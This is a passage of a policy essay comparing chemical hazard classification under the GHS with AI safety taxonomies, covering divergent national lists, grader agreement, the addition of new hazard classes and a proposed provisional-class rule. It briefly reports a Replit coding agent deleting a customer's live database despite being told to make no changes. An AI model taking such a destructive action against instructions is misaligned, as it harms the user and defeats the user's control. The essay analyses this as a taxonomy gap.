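Chemical regulators have had shared criteria since 2003, but their lists often classify the same chemical differently. Losing the warning label on a chemical or an AI-generated text would matter less if anyone who found it could classify it again and get the same result.

### Comparing national lists

*Developments in the GHS Global List Project* (Baird, 2017), a set of slides by a lawyer at the US Department of Labor, describes a comparison between Japan's official list and the opinions of the European Chemicals Agency's (ECHA) risk assessment committee. The two had 89 chemicals in common, and none had an identical classification in both.

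The slides don't define "identically classified". If every hazard class had to match, the test was strict. For example, if each chemical needed ten decisions and the two authorities agreed on 70% of them, they would match on all ten for only about 3% of chemicals (0.7 to the power of 10), or two or three out of 89. The EU's common list also concentrates on a few serious hazards, such as cancer, so an EU entry may have had no flammability classification to compare with Japan's. The figure is good evidence that complete classifications rarely match, but it doesn't show how much they differ.

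Comparing one hazard class at a time is more informative. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) does this for three long-term hazards, using the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. It starts from Malaysia's list, the shortest, and counts Categories 1A and 1B as the same.

| Hazard class | Chemicals compared | All four agree | Malaysia and EU | Malaysia and Japan | Malaysia and New Zealand |
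|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 143 | 54% | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Damage to inherited genes | 146 | 66% | 99% | 75% | 83% |
| Damage to reproduction | 145 | 37% | 99% | 46% | 73% |

Malaysia's regulators probably took most of their classifications from the EU, so the four lists amount to only about three independent sets of classifications. For 52 of the 145 chemicals, Japan's classification for reproductive toxicity differed from the one the other three shared.

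Even these percentages overstate how often the lists agree that a chemical is hazardous, because they also count agreement that a chemical is not. All four lists agreed about cancer for 77 chemicals, but none of them classified 58 of those as carcinogens. All four put the other 19 in the same cancer category, which is about 22% of the 85 chemicals that at least one list classified as carcinogens. However, some of the differences arise only because a chemical was missing from a list. The researchers kept such chemicals in the comparison and assumed that the country had not classified them yet.

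Gaps are common because the lists vary so much in length. Susa-Anderson (2017), in *Observations*, counted 7,951 substances on Taiwan's list, 4,623 on the EU's and 6 on Indonesia's.

The EU classifies one borate compound as a suspected carcinogen, while Japan's list gives "classification not possible" because it has no data. Japan's list is not mandatory, so two Japanese importers could follow different lists, and a worker could find a cancer warning on one drum of the compound but not on another.

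### The pilot for a global list

One remedy is to classify each chemical once for all countries. UNITAR raised the idea in 2008, after finding that four lists had different classifications for toluene, a common solvent. The United Nations' *Proposals from the informal working group on GHS implementation issues* (2010) reports that a subsequent survey of governments and industry found general support for a non-binding list that would start with heavily traded and seriously hazardous substances. All the respondents worried about resources and governance, and several insisted that suppliers should remain responsible for classifying their own products.

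The OECD then coordinated a trial, described in its *Report on the Pilot Project on Assessing the Potential Development* (2016). Three sponsors each used public data to draft a full classification of one substance. Reviewers had six weeks to comment, the sponsor replied in writing, and everyone discussed the remaining disputes in one or two online meetings.

| Substance | Sponsor | Sponsor's working days | Average days per reviewer | Comments |
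|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimethyltin dichloride | ECHA | 41.75 | 3.1 | 38 |
| Dicyclopentadiene | Russia | 43.5 | 5.0 | 217 |
| Di-n-butyl phthalate | United States | 28.5 | 6.9 | 118 |

Each sponsor spent 38 days on average, nearly 17 of them answering comments and revising. Reviewers averaged 5 days. The work took 18 to 20 months from the choice of substances to the final reports, although this includes time spent designing the template. The participants reached non-binding agreement on all three substances.

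Between five and seven countries or organisations commented on each substance. If each reviewer took the average time, the whole pilot took about 210 working days, or 70 per substance. At that rate, a list of 1,000 substances would take one person more than 300 years. The time per substance would presumably fall with practice, but the OECD concluded that a list was feasible only if countries made a sustained commitment of time and money.

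Three agreements out of three is very different from none out of 89. The pilot was small, and agreeing is easier when the outcome isn't binding. But the pilot's results suggest that the criteria are workable, and that experts can usually settle their differences once they review the same studies and have to answer each other's objections.

The project stalled politically. According to Baird, when the GHS Sub-Committee discussed it in July 2017, many members wanted to start work on a list, while a few, mainly the European Commission, urged caution. The slides give no reason for the caution. The EU already has a binding list of more than 4,000 entries, so the Commission may have been wary of a second list that contradicted it. One of the pilot's results could have changed the rules for packing a substance for transport, so even a non-binding list might have practical consequences.

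A majority of experts and industry representatives supported the idea at the next meeting, in December 2017, but Yazid and colleagues found no record of any discussion of it at a session a year later. Canada and the United States ran another survey and presented preliminary results in December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Globally Harmonized System* (2021). Reports to ECOSOC show that the Sub-Committee's work programme for 2019 and 2020 included "assessing the possible development" of a list, and that its programme for 2025 and 2026 included the same item, worded identically.

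### Where the differences come from

Authorities often start from different data. The GHS requires classifiers to use reliable existing studies but doesn't specify which ones. For dicyclopentadiene, the pilot's reviewers had oral toxicity tests on both rats and mice. Rats are usually the preferred species in test guidelines, but the reviewers generally agreed to use the mouse result, which supported a more cautious classification. A country that had only the rat study, or that followed the usual preference for rats, could have chosen a less severe category.

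Old studies may also lack the details that the criteria require. One skin test of di-n-butyl phthalate reported only a combined score of 0.54 out of 8, but the GHS requires separate scores for each animal. Suppliers may also sell different products under one name. Dicyclopentadiene that is less than 97% pure is a liquid at room temperature, while purer grades are solid, so the flammable liquid class may apply to some grades but not others.

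Countries should agree more often if they rely on the same evaluations. Yazid and colleagues suspected that the four authorities had all relied on the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), and found that its evaluations matched the EU's classifications for 66 of the 77 chemicals on which the four lists agreed. But 46 of those matches were chemicals that IARC had not listed, which the researchers counted as "not classified". Without them, the EU matched IARC on 20 of 31 chemicals, which is weaker evidence of a shared source.

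Experts can also read the same data differently. The reviewers of dimethyltin dichloride disagreed over whether it was a presumed or a suspected danger to unborn children (Category 1B or 2). They reached a consensus, but the OECD warned that such cases can lead to different classifications. The reviewers also debated whether the label should refer to the "immune system" or only to the thymus, the gland where they had seen the damage. Some preferred the vaguer phrase because the public would understand it.

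Authorities also reach different classifications because they work from different editions of the rules. In December 2021, the American workplace standard still followed the third edition of the GHS, although the UN had published the ninth. Even one country's list can mix versions. Japan's ministries have classified substances since fiscal 2006, and NITE's *Chemical Management*, a guide from the agency that publishes the results, notes that the information sources and criteria used can differ depending on which revision of the guidance was in use at the time.

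The law usually makes suppliers responsible for classifying their substances, so most classifications never go through a government committee. *Leveraging heterogeneous data* describes how ECHA publishes the number of supplier notifications for each of a substance's hazard categories, which lets buyers see when firms have classified the same substance differently. Countries' choices of optional categories also add to the differences, although Yazid and colleagues think these choices are similar enough for this to matter little.

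### Graders in different countries

AI testers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can give every grader exactly the same saved answer. Toxicologists may classify a chemical differently because their samples vary in purity, or because one relies on a rat study and another on a mouse study. Most of the remaining disagreement among AI graders comes from judgement and language.

The clearest figures are for hate speech. In 2024, Lee and colleagues published CREHate, a set of 1,580 English-language posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States had labelled as hateful or not. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts, and the two countries that differed most disagreed on 26%. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to sarcasm and to annotators' own views on divisive topics. Disagreement might be lower for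 chatbot answers, which may be less sarcastic than these human-written posts, but it might be higher among annotators who don't share a language.

The D3CODE dataset, also from 2024, shows the same tendency in a larger sample. Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to judge how offensive about 4,500 sentences were. Judgements varied considerably between regions, and people's moral values explained part of the variation. Clearer instructions might reduce variation caused by misunderstanding, but probably not by differences in values.

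Automated graders have trouble across languages as well. De Wynter and colleagues built RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts and outputs in 28 languages, and compared language models' ratings with those of native speakers. The models' accuracy was acceptable, but their ratings of a text's overall toxicity agreed poorly with the speakers' ratings. They did worst on subtle content, such as a belittling remark that contains no offensive word.

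### Classifiers built on different definitions

Safety classifiers are the closest AI equivalent to suppliers who classify their own products, because each company trains its classifier on its own definitions. In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The systems often classified the same sentence differently. Their classifications were more consistent for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than for those defined by education, economic class and personal interests.

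That pattern fits the differences between the written taxonomies, most of which name race but few of which name class. It also means a company could change its model's apparent hate rate by changing the classifier that grades it. AILuminate reduces this problem by using several judging models, but Ghosh and colleagues still list evaluator uncertainty among the benchmark's limitations.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

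Government institutes have begun to test models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led joint tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, tendency to make up answers and performance in several languages.

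The second exercise, which Singapore led, is more relevant to a shared taxonomy. Participants from nine jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya, France and the EU, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They used over 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, nonviolent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. People and a language model graded the answers. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. The participants concluded that they needed clearer guidelines for human graders and translations that suited the local culture.

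A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, again mainly to improve the methods.

These exercises show that institutes can run the same test, but they don't measure whether the institutes would classify the same output in the same way. In the multilingual exercise, the French and Korean graders read different answers. If the French answers got a worse score, the cause might have been the model, the translation or stricter French graders. To separate these causes, the network would have to give every institute the same saved answers.

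### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose two countries did grade the same 1,000 saved outputs and got these results:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A doesn't flag | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The two countries agree on 60 + 840 = 900 outputs, or 90%. But a third country that flagged nothing would also agree with Country A on 900.

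Cohen's kappa takes this into account. Country A flags 10% of the outputs and Country B flags 12%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both flag 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% and both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%, which makes 80.4% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that the countries actually cover:

kappa = (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.096 / 0.196 ≈ 0.49

A country that flagged nothing would have a kappa of 0. A value of 0.49 is well above chance but too low for a regulator to rely on another country's results. Both countries flag only 60 of the 160 outputs that at least one of them flags, and a company that wanted to satisfy both would have to block all 160.

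Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how many harmful outputs are in the set. If both countries had flagged 300 outputs and neither had flagged 600, with the same 40 and 60 in dispute, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be about 0.78. Institutes should therefore publish all four counts. They also need a fairly large set, because chance alone could move a kappa of 0.49 by about 0.1 in either direction with 1,000 outputs, and by about 0.3 with 100.

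### Examples, repeated trials and reasons

A shared set of classified examples would probably help most, since it shows graders where a boundary falls in a way that a definition can't. Some evidence comes from a 2023 test in which Meta's researchers ran the first Llama Guard classifier on text that OpenAI had labelled under a different taxonomy. It scored 0.837, where 1 is perfect. Giving it OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.847, and adding descriptions and a few examples raised it to 0.872. The gain was modest, and the researchers added the descriptions and examples together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

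Examples also need testing on people who didn't choose them. The three authors who graded answers to programming requests reached kappas above 0.9, but they had discussed the labels first. Repeated trials between institutes would show whether written guidance works without such discussion. Each institute would grade the same outputs separately, then they would discuss their disagreements and revise the guidance. New graders who had only read the guidance would then grade a fresh set of outputs. If the institutes reused the old outputs, agreement could rise just because people remembered the answers.

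Publishing reasons takes less work, and the chemical regulators' experience suggests that it is worthwhile. Yazid and colleagues could not confirm that the authorities had relied on IARC, because they found no published rationale for the classifications. Reviewers in the pilot sometimes couldn't tell which study was the basis for a proposed classification. When sponsors replied to comments in detail, participants could spend the meetings on the few issues that remained. According to the United Nations, Japan's expert told the Sub-Committee in 2021 that the country's classifications of about 3,200 substances were available along with the reasons.

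A rough estimate for an AI example set, with 1,000 outputs and ten countries that each use a different language, might look like this:

| Step | Assumptions | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Three graders per country, 3 minutes per output | 188 |
| Discussing disputes | 400 outputs, one delegate per country, 15 minutes each | 125 |
| Translation | 200 words per output into nine languages, 2,500 words a day | 720 |

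The figure of 400 disputes assumes that countries disagree about as often as in CREHate. The total is just over 1,000 working days, five times as many as for the chemical pilot, but it covers 1,000 examples instead of three substances. Each example therefore takes about one day, compared with 70 for a chemical. If people only checked machine translations, at perhaps 10,000 words a day, the total would fall to about 500 days. They would have to check carefully, because a mistranslated insult could move an output to a different severity level.

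Extending the set would cost more than these figures suggest. Dividing 1,000 outputs among twelve hazard classes leaves about 83 per class, too few to measure agreement reliably within each class. An institute would need about 12,000 outputs to calculate a separate kappa for every class as precisely as the one above. It would be more sensible to start with two or three classes in which countries already want the same thing, such as instructions for weapons.

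Some disagreements would remain after all of this. If only one of two countries counts contempt for an occupation as hate, their graders would disagree about outputs that express such contempt. Their published reasons would show that neither had made a mistake, and further training would not bring them closer.

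## How does a shared taxonomy take in new hazards?

Graders can agree on where an output belongs only if the taxonomy has a class for it. Scientists keep finding harms that the first edition of the GHS, published in 2003, did not cover. Regulators have added several classes through the UN, but at a pace AI developers would find very slow. In one case the EU acted without waiting for the UN.

### The two-year cycle

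The GHS Sub-Committee, the UN expert body that maintains the system, works in two-year periods and normally meets in Geneva every July and December, as UNITAR explains. A new class usually goes through five steps:

1. A government, or an observer such as an industry association, submits a paper.
2. The Sub-Committee adds the subject to its work programme and may give it to an informal working group of interested experts.
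3. The group drafts a text, and the Sub-Committee discusses it until members agree.
4. At the end of the two years, the parent Committee adopts all the agreed amendments together, and the UN publishes a new edition.
5. Each country decides whether and when to put the new edition into its own law.

The Sub-Committee has little formal meeting time. The schedule that ECOSOC received for 2025 and 2026 gives each of the four sessions five half-day meetings, or ten days in two years for the whole agenda. The Sub-Committee seems to have lost one of those sessions, a quarter of its time. The Compliance Center (2025), a company that sells compliance services, reported that the December 2025 session had moved to July 2026, which put its technical discussions on hold for seven months. OSHA's *International Programs* gives the new dates as 8 to 10 July, when the Sub-Committee had already planned to hold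 its next session.

The eleventh edition, the latest, expands the hazard class for substances that damage the ozone layer to include those that contribute to global warming. Many modern refrigerants don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the class didn't cover them before. The other, smaller amendments clarify the criteria for aerosols and chemicals under pressure, add guidance on testing for skin allergies without animals, and simplify some of the advice on labels.

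### Desensitised explosives, 2005 to 2024

Laboratories keep picric acid, an explosive, wet with water so that it is fairly safe to handle. If the water evaporates, a knock can set it off. Chemists call an explosive made safer in this way *desensitised*. The first edition of the GHS had no class for desensitised explosives.

Germany raised the gap, along with several other open issues, in the United Nations' *Updating of the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (2005). Its follow-up paper, the United Nations' *Substances having explosive properties and desensitized explosives* (2007), explains how some explosive properties went unclassified. Transport officials test a substance in its packaging and may decide that the package is not explosive. That is reasonable for transport, but factory workers take the substance out of its packaging. Musk xylene, a perfume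 ingredient, was sensitive to both heat and impact but had no GHS classification.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2005 | Germany's first paper |
| December 2007 and March 2008 | Working group meets |
| 4 September 2013 | Germany's full proposal |
| 2014 | UN Committee adopts the class, for the sixth edition |
| 27 March 2019 | EU adopts it |
| 17 October 2020 | EU law applies |
| 19 July 2024 | US workplace rule takes effect |

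The United Nations' *Report of the informal Working Group on Desensitised Explosives* (2008) lists experts from just five countries, one of which attended only the first meeting. The group considered adding a division to the existing class for explosives but preferred a separate class. Its first draft defined three types by descriptions such as "does not detonate", and the group had not yet discussed the label.

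Another five years passed before Germany submitted the 24-page *Implementation of a new Chapter 2.17 "Desensitized Explosives" in the GHS* (2013) to the United Nations. It came with a new part for the UN's manual of tests, so developing the tests probably took much of that time. The final class has four categories based on how fast a packaged quantity burns. Category 1 runs from 300 to 1,200 kg per minute, and anything faster is still classed as an explosive. The rules also address evaporation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/521* (2019) requires every label to mention the greater risk of explosion if the desensitising agent is reduced, and the data sheet to give the product's shelf life.

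Negotiators therefore took nine years to agree on the class. It applied in the EU fifteen years after negotiations began. The American rule that includes it took effect after almost nineteen years, and suppliers then had more time to comply. OSHA had gone twelve years without updating its standard, then moved all of it at once from the third edition of the GHS to mainly the seventh (OSHA, 2024), so the American delay had little to do with explosives.

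### Countries on different editions

The EU applied the class for desensitised explosives almost four years before the American rule took effect, but it is behind the United States on *chemicals under pressure*. These are liquids or solids, such as spray adhesive in a canister, that a gas pressurises in a container other than an aerosol can. The United Nations introduced criteria for them in the eighth edition of the GHS, in 2019. American regulators included them in their 2024 update, although it mostly followed the seventh edition. *EU CLP Update* (Moseley, 2026) explains that the EU gave notice of its own amendment on 17 August 2026. The amendment would incorporate the eighth to eleventh editions together, and the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

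Australia has required the seventh edition since January 2023, and Canada's transition to it, with some provisions from the eighth, ended in December 2025. Russia has aligned several standards with the seventh. All these countries are behind the UN, but they follow roughly the same edition, which is probably better for exporters than if half followed the eleventh and half the third.

### The EU's 2023 hazard classes

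The EU has created hazard classes that do not exist in the GHS, without waiting for the UN to act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) added classes for *endocrine disruptors*, which cause harm by altering the hormone system, and for *persistent* chemicals, which hardly break down and either build up in living things or move easily through water.

The Commission wanted a single, legally binding way to identify endocrine disruptors in all EU law, because existing criteria covered only pesticides and biocides. It also linked these chemicals to birth defects, cancer, diabetes and obesity. For persistent chemicals, its main argument was that contamination is hard to undo. After a factory stops releasing one, the amount already in the environment does not readily fall, and some mobile chemicals get through even the most advanced treatment of drinking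 water.

A substance is a Category 1 endocrine disruptor if there is good evidence of hormonal activity, of harm, and of a plausible biological link between the two. Category 2 requires evidence of the same three things, but the evidence can be weaker. Suppliers had to classify new substances from 1 May 2025 and substances already on the market from 1 November 2026 (Palermo 2026, *New CLP Hazard Classes*).

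The European Commission decided that any new pictogram should come from the UN first, so that all GHS countries could use it. A European label can therefore warn of endocrine disruption only in words.

Trading partners can object that a firm shipping one solvent to Germany and Canada may now need an extra warning for Germany, which is the kind of duplication the GHS was meant to end. The American Coatings Association, a trade group, lists the EU's additions as "non-GHS hazard classes". The EU will also be reluctant to accept different criteria in negotiations with other governments, because its suppliers have already paid to comply with its own. The EU can reply that the building-block approach stops authorities from redefining agreed classes, but not from giving extra information.

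A further, scientific objection is that a new class for chemicals that disrupt hormones would add little if most of them already have a warning for damage to fertility or to an organ.

The UN talks are mainly about this overlap. The Sub-Committee set up an informal working group to consider the EU's classes, according to a British government answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). The OECD's *Report on the State of the Science to Address Endocrine Disrupters* reviewed the available test methods for the talks and recorded a "diversity of expert views".

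HEJSupport (2026), an environmental group that took part in the working group's meeting on 20 May 2026, reports that the work was still at an early stage of "gap analysis". The EU and the United States are choosing a subset from more than 600 substances to see whether the existing classes cover them. The Netherlands, which leads this work, wants to limit, but not exclude, substances that already have severe classifications. Participants from the United States, Canada and the chemical industry questioned the selection, and some commenters stressed that substances with severe classifications should be included where relevant.

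The dispute matters because the choice of sample could decide the result. Suppose 60 out of every 100 endocrine disruptors already have a severe classification. A representative sample would show a gap of 40%, the share without one. A sample in which only 20 out of 100 had that classification would show a gap of 80%, even though neither the chemicals nor the criteria had changed.

If the group finds a gap, it could propose work for 2027 and 2028. The Committee could then adopt a class in December 2028 at the earliest, more than three years after the EU's first deadline. Meanwhile, WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026) announced the first major global assessment since 2012, which found stronger and broader evidence that these chemicals harm people and wildlife. That supports the EU's concern but doesn't show that the chemicals need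 a class of their own.

The EU faced delays even when it acted alone. It had until 11 June 2026 to add substances it had already identified under other laws to its common list. It missed the deadline, according to Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* (2026).

### Hazards without a class

Regulators can also warn about a hazard before, or instead of, giving it a class, for example through supplementary text on the label. For gases that suffocate people by displacing oxygen, the eleventh edition offers the phrase "May displace oxygen and be fatal". An authority may require the phrase or let suppliers decide whether to use it (CIRS Group, 2025).

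The United States has a more general provision, the *hazard not otherwise classified*. It covers a harmful physical or health effect that a classifier identifies from scientific evidence but that does not meet the criteria for any existing class. The supplier describes the effect on the safety data sheet but does not have to put it on the label.

OSHA (2014) bars suppliers from using the provision for an effect that has a class but falls below the cut-off, or for one in a category that the United States chose not to adopt, such as the mildest level of poisoning. It also excludes ordinary accidents, so water does not qualify just because boiling water scalds people. Without these limits, the provision could bring back what regulators had deliberately left out.

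Combustible dusts such as fine flour or sawdust can explode in air, but the GHS had no class for them when the United States adopted the system in 2012. OSHA (2013) explains that it kept its existing coverage by adding combustible dust to its definition of a hazardous chemical. Otherwise, American workers would have lost a protection they already had.

An AI taxonomy could copy both the provision and its limits. A grader who found a harmful output that fitted no class would mark it "not otherwise classified" and describe the harm in a sentence or two. A country that had left out the class for hate could not use this entry to count hate, because the shared taxonomy would already have a class for it. The people revising the taxonomy would need the descriptions because they could not identify new hazards from a number alone.

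### How AI taxonomies have changed

AI taxonomies have changed much faster, partly because most of them need no legislation. MLCommons published version 0.5 of its benchmark in April 2024 with thirteen hazard classes, seven of which it tested. Version 1.0 followed in December with twelve, after MLCommons dropped elections. Llama Guard 3 still has that class because Meta built it on the earlier list. In 2025 MLCommons added a French version and a test of *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), but no new hazard classes.

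The older lists are a poor fit for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools. Llama Guard 3's fourteenth class, abuse of a code interpreter, was an early attempt to cover actions. But it is about users who try to misuse the tool, and an agent can also do damage by mistake. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to make no changes. None of AILuminate's twelve classes describes this well, because nobody asked for anything harmful and the damage came from a command the agent ran.

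When each body revises its list of hazards separately, the lists can diverge even though each decision may be reasonable. This happened with manipulation in 2025. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, but the April 2025 revision dropped it and left it to other policies. Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that developers must always assess, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its own safety framework.

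OpenAI has also changed how it classifies loss of control. Its 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy". The 2025 version replaced this with a class for AI that speeds up its own development, and moved several related subjects, including self-replication and the undermining of safeguards, into a second tier of "research categories". OpenAI thinks the hazards in this tier could cause severe harm, but it can't yet measure them well enough to track them fully. A similar tier would be useful in a shared taxonomy because it would let people start collecting evidence on a hazard before they agree on a cut-off value.

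### What incidents could reveal

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, and covers the kind of harm, its severity, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing. Reporters describe the harm itself, so they can file a report even if no taxonomy of outputs has a class for what happened.

An analyst could look for missing classes by trying to put the output behind each incident report into an existing class. Suppose 60 of a year's 2,000 reports fit nowhere. Some reports will always be odd, so that total means little. But if 25 of the 60 describe an agent that deleted somebody's data, the taxonomy probably lacks a class, and the analyst already has 25 examples to help define it.

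The OECD framework's fields for harm would put the Replit case under economic harm or damage to property, alongside a fraud or a crashed delivery robot, so the analyst would have to read the written descriptions to see that the deletions belong together. An analyst could do this for 60 reports but not for thousands, so a language model would probably sort the reports first and people would check its groups.

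Incident reports also miss many hazards. Many databases rely on the press, so a new kind of harm in a country with little technology reporting may take years to appear. A hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone usually produces no report at all. Test results should therefore also trigger a review, especially for weapons and loss of control, where nobody should wait for 25 examples. A rise in reports may only mean that more people are using AI, so analysts should also compare the number of reports with the number of users.

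### Fifteen years and fourteen months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart, with several other models in between. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 fourteen months later. The hazard class for desensitised explosives took 181 months to go from the first paper to enforceable EU law, about six times the gap between the two OpenAI models and thirteen times the gap between the two Anthropic ones. At the same speed, an AI hazard class proposed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would become binding on companies in December 2037.

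The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chemical regulators, because a new model doesn't usually create a new kind of harm. New classes are necessary mainly when AI systems start doing something different, such as running commands on a user's computer. That happens less often than new model releases, but still more than once every fifteen years.

Drafters of an AI taxonomy can also save time in the middle of the process. Explosives experts had to develop a burning test, whereas graders can try out a draft definition on saved outputs within weeks. MLCommons went from the first version of its hazard taxonomy to the second in eight months. The last step, when each country changes its law, would be slower, and faster drafting can't do much to shorten it.

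### A rule for provisional classes

The chemical experience suggests that deciding to start collecting evidence on a hazard should be separate from deciding to regulate it. A *provisional class* would start the evidence collection without a decision to regulate. The numbers below are judgements that the keepers of a taxonomy could adjust after a few years of use.

The taxonomy's keepers must open a review if, within twelve months, they receive at least 20 similar incident reports from three or more countries that fit no existing class. They must also open one if two independent institutes show in tests that a model can produce a very severe output that fits no existing class. A government can propose a new class without meeting either condition, as Germany did for the GHS in 2005.

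In the **gap test**, graders try to sort a few hundred examples into the existing classes. The keepers publish how they will choose the examples before grading starts, to avoid a dispute like the one over endocrine disruptors. If the existing classes cover nearly all the examples, the keepers amend a definition instead of adding a class.

If there is a gap, the keepers publish a provisional class within six months of opening the review, with a definition, sample outputs and a temporary number. Testers and people who run incident databases start using the class. The keepers ask governments not to attach penalties or reporting duties to it yet, but cannot stop governments from doing so.

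The class lapses after 24 months unless the keepers confirm it. To confirm it, they need evidence that graders in different countries can apply it consistently and that it covers harmful outputs the other classes miss. They may extend the deadline once, by 12 months. OpenAI's research categories have no such deadline, so a subject could stay in one indefinitely.

An update from version 2.0 to 2.1 may add examples or provisional classes, but only an update to version 3 may change a confirmed definition or cut-off value. The keepers never reuse a class number, even after they drop the class. Each law or test report cites the version it follows.

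Each new version also needs a crosswalk from the previous one, because most changes affect old results in one of a few ways:

| Change | What testers do with old results |
|---|---|
| New name, same definition | Keep them |
| Two classes merge | Combine the counts, without counting any output twice |
| One class splits | Regrade the saved outputs |
| Definition changes | Regrade the saved outputs |
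| New class | Mark "not assessed", then regrade if possible |

The entry "not assessed" keeps people from mistaking a missing assessment for a finding of no hazard. The European chemicals database has the same problem with its new hazard classes, for which "hazard class not assessed" was the default entry. Palermo notes that the database will stop accepting this entry once the transition ends, and that companies should explain why a substance doesn't meet the criteria.

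Regrading can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose a model gives violating answers 3.0% of the time under version 2, and its successor does so 4.5% of the time under version 3. The new model looks 50% worse. But if testers regrade the old model's saved answers under version 3 and get 4.2%, the revision accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, and the new model is only slightly worse. Even 4.2% may be too low, because the old prompts were not written to provoke the harm that the new class covers.

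Manipulation would have been a good candidate for this procedure. If a shared taxonomy had given it a provisional class in early 2024, the keepers would have had to confirm or drop that class by early 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU could still have made their own decisions in 2025, but they would have had a common definition and some comparable test results to work from.

### The case against frequent revision

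Frequent revision would widen the differences between countries. American regulators moved to the seventh edition of the GHS in 2024, seven years after the UN published it. Since new editions come out every two years, this left them three editions behind. With annual editions and the same delay, they would have been seven behind. A government with few technical staff would probably fall further behind.

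Each change to the taxonomy also creates work for companies, which have to rewrite test prompts, retrain filters and explain to customers why a score has changed. Large developers can handle this work, but a small firm that builds on somebody else's model may have only one person to do it.

New classes can also reflect news coverage more than danger. After a widely reported incident, politicians will want a class for it, and once the class exists, people will build products, budgets or careers around it. An expiry date makes a weak class easier to drop, but supporters will press the keepers to confirm the class. The keepers may find it easier to agree than to explain publicly why a harm no longer needs its own class.

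These are good reasons to keep confirmed definitions stable, perhaps for four years at a time, but weaker ones for delaying a provisional class. Countries that ignore a provisional class lose little, since they can keep following the last full version. Testers who use it gain data they may not be able to collect later, because a developer may withdraw an old model before anyone tests it for the new hazard.

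During the overlap between versions, developers could still report whichever score looks better. To prevent this, the keepers could ask them to publish results under both versions for the first year after a full revision. This would double the grading for that year but require no extra prompts or model runs, and it would show buyers directly how much the revision had changed the scores.

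## Who should keep a shared taxonomy, and with what legal force?

In June 1998, three years before they finished the last criteria, the GHS negotiators chose a body to maintain their system. They wanted one that could keep the text up to date at little cost, and they did not settle what would happen when countries applied it differently.

### Five possible homes

The coordinating group set out its reasoning in a paper for ECOSOC, the UN Economic and Social Council. An annex compares five options:

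| Home | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| An existing UN body, such as the ILO | Broad participation | No single body had all the expertise |
| The OECD or a similar body | Knew test methods and chemicals policy | Only developed countries belonged to the OECD |
| The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Well known for setting standards | Too few governments, and a risk of trade disputes |
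| The UN transport committee, reorganised | Proven, widely supported and cheap | Might disrupt its work on transport |
| A separate working group under ECOSOC | Would leave transport work alone | Needed new political decisions, and could be either costly or ineffective |

The worry about trade disputes comes from a World Trade Organization agreement, which generally requires governments to base product rules on international standards where these exist. The GHS lets a country leave out whole hazard classes. If it had been an ISO standard, an exporting country might have challenged an importing country that adopted only part of it. Choosing the UN may not have removed this risk, because the agreement doesn't limit "international standards" to ISO standards.

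The transport committee won largely because it already existed. Some countries did not want more UN committees, and nobody had money for a new organisation. The committee and its sub-committee already met for 38 days every two years, and the group proposed to fit the chemical work into that time. Under the final arrangement, the new GHS Sub-Committee could meet for up to ten of the 38 days and the parent Committee for three, which left at least 25 for transport.

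The annex lists ten advantages and one disadvantage for this option. The group had already chosen it, so the comparison may have been written partly to justify that choice. One listed advantage was that there would be no start-up costs, but the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for the biennium 2000-2001* (1999) included a request for an extra $149,800 to pay for one professional and one clerical worker for 2001, which was still very cheap for a worldwide system.

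### How the Sub-Committee decides

Any UN member state can apply to join the Sub-Committee, and industry associations, trade unions and other groups can take part but not vote. The founding resolution makes the Sub-Committee the "custodian" of the GHS. The Sub-Committee keeps the text up to date, writes guidance on how to apply it and promotes its use. The parent Committee approves the work programme and endorses the results, but ECOSOC did not expect the Committee to reopen technical questions.

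The resolution asks both bodies to work by consensus "whenever possible". If they can't reach consensus, ECOSOC's ordinary rules of procedure allow a decision by simple majority, so one country can delay a change but has no formal veto. The transport committee had asked for those rules to apply, according to a 1999 report to ECOSOC.

In practice, a few members can delay decisions for years, as they did with the proposed global list of classified chemicals. The majority that favoured the list could presumably have called a vote, but members of a voluntary system gain little by outvoting countries that can then refuse to adopt the result.

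### What the 1998 paper left open

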